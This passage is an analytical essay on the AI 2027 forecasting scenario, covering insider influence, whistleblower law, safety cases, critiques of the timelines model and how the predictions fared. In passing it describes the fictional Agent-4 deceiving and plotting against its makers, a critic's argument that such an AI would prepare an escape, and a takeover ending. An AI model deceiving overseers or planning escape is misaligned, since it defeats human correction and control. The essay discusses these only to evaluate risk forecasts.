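Alexander thought that if the takeoff lasted only about a year, people already inside the companies would decide whether to give up speed for readable reasoning, since a grassroots campaign or a new law would come too late. He borrowed the phrase "ten people on the inside" for this idea from a post on the forum LessWrong. A company's leaders would decide how much safety mattered, its alignment team would need the skill to achieve it, and ordinary employees could grumble or revolt if the company behaved irresponsibly. The national security agencies could object too, but he doubted they would.

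The number is almost literal in the scenario, where the committee that decides Agent-4's fate has ten votes. Government officials hold some of them, so the state plays a larger part than Alexander's summary suggests.

The claim about laws applies only to those that politicians start writing during the takeoff, since any they pass beforehand will already be in force. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broad AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed a narrower one, SB 53, a year later. The year between them is longer than the nine-month takeoff in the story, but SB 53 is now law.

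Alexander was probably too hopeful about ordinary employees as a check on the companies. OpenBrain's staff do have some influence, and their protests make the White House back down when it considers replacing the chief executive in October 2027. But in May, when the government demands security clearances, OpenBrain sidelines or fires some employees who sympathise with AI safety, fearing they might blow the whistle. It can do without them because AIs already do so much of the work. By June, most of its remaining staff can't usefully contribute. Strikes work only while the employer needs the strikers, so in a fast takeoff employees lose that leverage at the point when they would most need it.

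This also affects Alexander's tentative career advice. He opposed campaigns that urge safety-minded people to quit AI companies, and he was tempted to tell them to join as fast as possible. He reasoned that if an average engineer turns down a job, the company hires another average engineer, so AI arrives at about the same time and the company has one fewer employee worried about safety. He made an exception for geniuses who would greatly speed up the research.

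One argument for quitting is that someone who joins to make AI safer may spend most days making it more capable, and may also make the company look more responsible than it is. Salaries, shares and friendships can change people's judgement, and confidentiality agreements can keep them quiet. Alexander's argument about replacement assumes that people leave one at a time. If a hundred experienced researchers left together, the company would struggle to replace them, and the public would want to know why they left.

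Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, is an example of what leaving can achieve. AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, credits his case with influencing bills in Congress, California and Michigan. But people listened to him partly because he had worked at OpenAI, so his career supports joining as much as leaving. The bigger weakness in Alexander's advice is that a company can easily ignore employees who are easy to replace. His advice makes more sense for people whose jobs would give them a say in safety decisions or access to evidence that few others see.

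### Safety cases, whistleblowers and auditors

Alexander thought involving anyone beyond the ten would help a lot. His example was the safety case, a structured written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. He thought that if companies published their safety cases, voluntarily or by law, hundreds of people would examine their plans instead of tens.

Kokotajlo had already proposed this in October 2024 with Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst who disagreed with him about SB 1047. In *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), an opinion piece for *Time*, they asked companies to publish safety cases, with sensitive details removed, even for models used only internally. Internal models matter because OpenBrain relies on Agent-4 before the public has heard of it. Publishing the safety cases was meant to let scientists and the public find mistakes,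 and no regulator would have to approve them. They also wanted companies to announce major new capabilities when they first saw them, publish the goals and principles they train models to follow, and protect whistleblowers.

Outsiders can check whether a published argument makes sense, but they may have to take the evidence on trust, as readers of METR's heavily redacted report on Anthropic did. Public review can also be too slow. By September 2027 in the story, OpenBrain makes a year of algorithmic progress every week, so a month-long review would assess an AI that was already out of date.

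In the scenario, the leaked memo brings in more outsiders than anything else. Congress demands testimony, foreign leaders call for a pause, and the White House sets up the committee that votes on Agent-4. Alexander's post does not discuss whistleblowing by name, and the policy argument is Kokotajlo and Ball's.

A real employee who did the same would have only partial protection. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that California's older law covers workers who report lawbreaking, internally or to the government, but not those who report serious dangers that break no law. A memo warning that an AI may be deceiving its makers could easily go unprotected. SB 53 extends protection to people who disclose "critical risks" from the most advanced AI. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would bar companies from retaliating against current or former employees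 who lawfully tell the government about wrongdoing. Even so, it might not help the whistleblower in *AI 2027*, who goes to the *New York Times*. Some companies may also resist milder forms of openness. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign asking companies to publish details of their whistleblowing systems.

The White House accord should bring in some outsiders. The six signatories have agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). They are due to have minimum standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027, and they aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance. The auditors have no deadline to finish, and none of these commitments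 obliges a company to publish what the auditors find. An auditor may see evidence that a company would cut from a public safety case, but a few auditors reporting in private fall far short of the hundreds of readers Alexander wanted. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has also agreed to some form of embedded outside evaluators, which could give a few more people a close view.

Employees have begun to speak up as well. Axios reported in November 2026 that many at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer thought their companies' strongest internal models were safe to release, and that some wanted training to stop. This is the grumbling Alexander had in mind, and it reached the public without a leaked memo. But readers could not examine the evidence behind it as they could with a published safety case, and the companies' leaders still decide whether to keep training.

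## What writing a detailed scenario can and cannot show

### The case for telling a story

Forecasters usually answer narrow questions, such as whether an event will happen by a certain date, and give each answer a probability. Kokotajlo encourages everyone to do this and sees stories as an addition to it. In an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, he said that writing out a possibility in full can make it seem more or less likely. A writer who starts with a crazy-sounding future may find that every step makes sense, or may find plot holes that can't be fixed.

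Daniel Kokotajlo's example comes from "What 2026 Looks Like", his 2021 forecast. Partway through writing it, he had to decide what chatbots would say about themselves and what they wanted. He says he thought of the question only because the story had reached that point.

Detail also gives critics something to correct. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 stays in its data centre because it has no reason to leave. Harms, who went through the story month by month, replied that a real Agent-4 would have read *AI 2027*, including the ending in which a committee shuts it down, and would prepare an escape. Nobody could raise that objection to a general warning about fast takeoffs. Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, thought the way to get good criticism was to post a wrong answer at length and listen to the replies.

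Stories also reach more people. Almost a million people visited the scenario's website in the first few weeks, and Vice President JD Vance said he had read it. Lifland told AXRP that the attention was at about the 90th percentile of his expectations.

The AI 2027 team's best example of learning from the writing is an ending they abandoned, in which humanity gets a long slowdown. Someone writing a policy paper can recommend slowing down for several years in one sentence, but a scenario writer has to say who agrees to it, why they keep their word and what their rivals do in the meantime. The team could not find answers they believed. That is useful to know, although another team might have found an ending that this one missed.

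### Which lessons count as findings

Four of Alexander's ten lessons, on open models, desperate rivals, insiders and special economic zones, follow mostly from assuming that the takeoff lasts a year or less. These deductions are worth making, since someone could believe in a fast takeoff for years without noticing what it implies for open models. But they aren't evidence that a fast takeoff will happen, so a reader who expects the takeoff to last ten years can accept all four deductions without changing that forecast.

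Alexander supported four other takeaways with evidence from outside the story, such as Ford's wartime bomber factory. They covered hacking, rapid automation, superhuman persuasion and a software-only takeoff. The team could have published these takeaways and the evidence for them without writing a story.

The remaining two lessons, on neuralese and on the order of inventions, look most like products of writing the scenario. Its two endings begin at the same point, so something had to separate them, and whether the AI's reasoning was readable became one of the main differences. An author also has little reason to ask whether lie detectors will arrive before a treaty until two presidents in the story have to trust each other. Still, a plot can depend on something that would hardly matter in reality. Both lessons began as hypotheses, and only the one about neuralese has since gained much evidence,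 from experiments on how easily training can make an AI's written reasoning less honest.

### Why detail makes a story less likely

Each added detail makes a story less likely to come true as written. If a story needs ten independent steps and each is 80% likely, the chance of all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. In *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, supposed that the darker ending needed eight steps with a 5% chance each, which gives about four chances in a hundred billion. He also warned that people judge vivid stories badly. In an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, many people thought a woman called Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller at all.

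Kokotajlo agrees, and told Collier that a complete story is much less likely to be true than a few targeted claims. But many of the steps have the same causes, and Marcus assumed for simplicity that they were independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI research is easy to automate, making each of ten steps 95% likely, and a 50% chance that it is hard, making each 65% likely. Each step is still 80% likely overall, but the chance of all ten rises from 11% to about 31%.

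Many details are also dispensable. In the race ending, the AI kills almost everyone, but Lifland said on AXRP that he put the chance of a misaligned AI killing all humans below 50%. He thinks humanity has already lost by the end of 2027 in the story, when it can no longer take back control. But Marcus was right that a probability for each important step would have helped readers see which guesses mattered.

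As Lifland has acknowledged, choosing the likeliest event each month also leaves out surprises. Scenario writers could add some at random, but then any one scenario would probably contain the wrong ones. Several scenarios with different surprises would give a better picture.

The title encouraged people to treat one story as a firm prediction. Harms expected readers to later call the scenario too fast, and he wished the authors had warned of this more prominently than in a footnote. Lifland later agreed that the name had helped focus more attention on the date than the team had anticipated, and that some readers were annoyed to learn that 2027 was not the authors' median. Kokotajlo later thought "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have been a better title. Still, a short name with a year in it is easy to remember, and Lifland thought many readers had rightly concluded that superhuman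 AI could arrive soon.

### The trouble with the timelines model

The most detailed criticism of the forecasts came in June 2025 from titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist. The timelines model relied heavily on METR's "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI can complete with a given success rate. In one version of the model, to which the forecasters gave about a 40% chance, the time horizon doubles in 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times then add up to

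4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

The time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. When someone changed the starting value in the full model from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, though the median moved to 2035.

The forecasters argued for such a curve because going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks seems easier than going from one day to two. That is reasonable, but it doesn't justify choosing 10%. With 5%, the time horizon becomes infinite after 90 months, and with 20%, after less than two years. titotal drew six curves that could each be made to fit the data with some plausible excuse. On some, superhuman coders arrive in less than a year, and on others they never arrive.

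The team paid titotal a $500 bounty, corrected several mistakes and admitted that a graph they had shared did not represent a typical run of the model. The revised version's median dates for the arrival of superhuman coders were 2029 and 2030, but it still gave a roughly 25–40% chance that they would arrive by the end of 2027. Lifland told AXRP that titotal was right about some details but too dismissive of this kind of work.

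titotal thought people should make plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty instead of basing life decisions on such a model. One reply, *The practical value of flawed models*, questions whether plans like that exist in AI governance, and argues that being unprepared for early AI would cost more than preparing too soon. This is a good argument for taking short timelines seriously, but it doesn't make the model any more accurate.

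The team has since relied less on the time horizon. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that the old method had "huge weaknesses" and introduced one based on how much AI speeds up programmers. They assume that the excess of this speedup over 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast in August 2026, that the excess doubled every five months, and that full automation of coding corresponded to a speedup of 20. Growing from 1 to 19 takes the excess about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts full automation of coding in May 2028.

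Those inputs are still partly guesses, but readers can easily test them. If AI made programmers only 1.2 times as fast in August, the date moves back by about a year. That speedup is the top of the range in a METR study that METR thought had underestimated the effect. Changing a percentage that nobody had measured could shift the old model's date by much more.

### Whose interests the story serves

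In August 2025 the blogger SE Gyges argued that the scenario assumed what would have to be true for OpenAI to be a good investment. OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year, so its investors had to believe that research would soon lead to something far more profitable than chatbot subscriptions. In the story, OpenBrain achieves this, stays months ahead of every competitor and has an annual revenue of $191 billion by October 2027. Gyges suspected that Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, could not imagine a future other than the one the company described, but did not accuse him of promoting OpenAI on purpose. Marcus called such stories practically marketing material for AI companies, and worried that a plot about a race between the United States and China would encourage hawks in both countries.

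A forecast can serve a company's interests and still be right, and companies rarely promote a product by saying it will kill almost everyone. It is more useful to check each assumption separately. *Comments on “AI 2027”* called the revenue forecast implausible because it had OpenAI earning $140 billion in 2027, when OpenAI predicted $125 billion for 2029. Yet in 2025 OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than in the story. The assumption of a single leader looks weaker. Harms, who shares the authors' fears, thought the scenario was very wrong to put OpenBrain three months or more ahead of its American rivals, and in 2026 several companies were still close competitors.

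Marcus's worry about hawks has some support. When an interviewer asked Vance whether America could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause. But American politicians were worried about China long before *AI 2027*, and Vance at least treated a pause as something to consider.

### How the predictions turned out

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the predictions for 2025 in February 2026 and estimated that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the story. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July, as more data came in, and to 70–90% in August. The February estimate would have been 75% if they had averaged all the predictions individually, but they preferred to group them by category first.

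AI 2027 came close on OpenAI's revenue, predicting an annual rate of $18 billion when the actual rate reached about $20 billion. It also came close on METR's time horizon, which grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the model that matched the story's dates, though only 0.66 times as fast as in the faulty graph that the team had originally shared. The clearest miss was SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. AI 2027 predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's valuation also lagged the story. It was $500 billion in October 2025, while the leading company in the story reaches that value in June.

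At 65% of the story's pace, the 21 months from publication to the start of the takeoff would take about 32, so the takeoff would begin in late 2027 and end in superintelligence in mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. These estimates assume a steady pace, and the authors expected slower growth in computing power to delay things further unless AI made up for it. The grades also cover only the most ordinary part of the story, such as test scores a few months ahead, which are much easier to predict than whether Agent-4 will plot against its makers.

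FutureSearch, a forecasting company, contributed the most cautious estimates to the original timelines research and found the story far-fetched. A year later, in its April 2026 *AI 2027 Update*, its forecasters saw an unnerving number of parallels with real events. In both the story and reality, an AI became a good hacker as a side effect of learning to code, and its maker kept it from the public. The real AI was Mythos Preview. A looser parallel involves the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry. In the story, the government considers using it to bring AI resources together, while the real Pentagon threatened to use it to make Anthropic remove safety limits.

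FutureSearch acknowledged that it could not count how many details were right. Anyone who searches a long story for matches will find some. FutureSearch's forecast for superhuman coders moved by only a year, from 2032 to 2031.

Kokotajlo's 2021 essay can be checked against more years of events. He foresaw AI that writes "notes to self" before answering, teams of AI agents, and training runs costing over $100 million that revenue would pay for by 2023. He also described 2026 as the age of the AI assistant. But he wrongly expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024, a flood of AI propaganda to appear, and the internet to divide into separate systems for different ideologies. He told Collier that he had basically been wrong about propaganda, though he was still unsure how large its effects had been.

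Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, sees the same pattern in *AI 2027*, with technical forecasts roughly on track and political ones doing worse. In the story, China brings its AI companies and chips together by mid-2026, but in December 2026 DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai were still competing independently. Harms had doubted this prediction in 2025 because he thought China was content to follow closely behind. According to Nardo, forecasters can predict AI's abilities by extending lines on a graph, but they can't use that method to predict how the public will react to an accident or whether America and China will negotiate. The American parallels that FutureSearch found are a partial exception. Even so, the second half of *AI 2027* depends on a committee vote and a treaty, the kind of events that forecasters have predicted least well.

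The authors' forecasts moved later, then earlier. They now use "Automated Coder" for AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it to write code. During 2025, slower progress than expected and changes to their model pushed their median dates for this milestone later, and by January 2026 Kokotajlo's was late 2029 and Lifland's early 2032. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) brought these forward to mid-2028 and mid-2030, partly because they now thought the time horizon was doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half.

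Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered his estimate of the time horizon needed for an Automated Coder from three years to one. That is about 1.6 fewer doublings, which would take roughly six months at the new rate. By August his median was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030. In November the team moved its forecasts earlier again.

Forecasters who follow the evidence should sometimes move their dates later and sometimes earlier, though critics can reasonably ask what a forecast is worth if it moves by two years within eight months. The team had never claimed much precision. In August, Lifland and colleagues published each forecaster's 80% probability range, which ran from January 2027 to April 2030 for Kokotajlo and from June 2027 to October 2070 for Lifland.

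### From predicting to planning

In July 2026 the team used another scenario, *AI 2040*, to describe what they thought governments should do (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). They called it a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, America and China make a deal that delays superintelligence by ten years, the long slowdown that the team could not write convincingly for *AI 2027*. This time they only had to believe that the plan was "plausible enough to aim for", not that governments would probably choose it.

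A low probability is less damaging to a plan than to a prediction, because publishing a plan may persuade people to follow it. The plan still has to work, and detail makes its weak points easier to find. One reader, Csaba Tóth, pointed out that by 2028 the politicians in the story have apparently accepted the AI safety community's view of the world. Tóth also doubted that a government frightened enough to make a deal with China would leave superintelligence in private hands when it could take over the companies.

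*AI 2040* is a second story by mostly the same people, so it cannot replace stories by people who disagree with them. Lifland told AXRP he was disappointed by how few good ones had appeared, given how much attention *AI 2027* received. Some critics have made predictions, though. *My AI Predictions for 2027* predicted that AI would not substantially speed up software projects and would still make mistakes that no five-year-old would. METR's findings at Anthropic make the first prediction look doubtful, but at least readers can grade a list of predictions. A full rival story would also have to explain why AI progress slowed and what the companies did next.

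AI may soon make such stories easier to produce and check. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reported that specialised AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. Conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens, remain a challenge. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on them about a year earlier, it did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. A scenario is a long chain of conditional questions, so if AI could answer them well, scenario writers could put a probability on every step, as Marcus wanted, and follow hundreds of branches instead of two. They could also find the steps where a small change in probability matters most.

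Even a correct answer to a conditional question can mislead a planner. Suppose that dangerous and fairly safe AIs are equally common, and that companies slow down in 80% of the dangerous cases but only 20% of the safe ones. Slowing down halves the risk of disaster, from 60% to 30% with a dangerous AI and from 4% to 2% with a safe one. Disaster then follows in about 24% of the cases where a company slows down and about 15% of those where it doesn't. Slowing down looks harmful, even though it reduces the risk for both kinds of AI, because companies mostly do it when their AI is dangerous.

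To learn whether a decision would help, forecasters have to compare cases that differ only in that decision. Alexander suggested that AI could do this by working through far more combinations of circumstances than people can. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing the idea in Freeciv, a computer strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

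AI progress may be the hardest subject for the best human and AI forecasters, who, according to Alexander, have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and it solved one in November. Scenarios built from their forecasts would probably show AI advancing too slowly.
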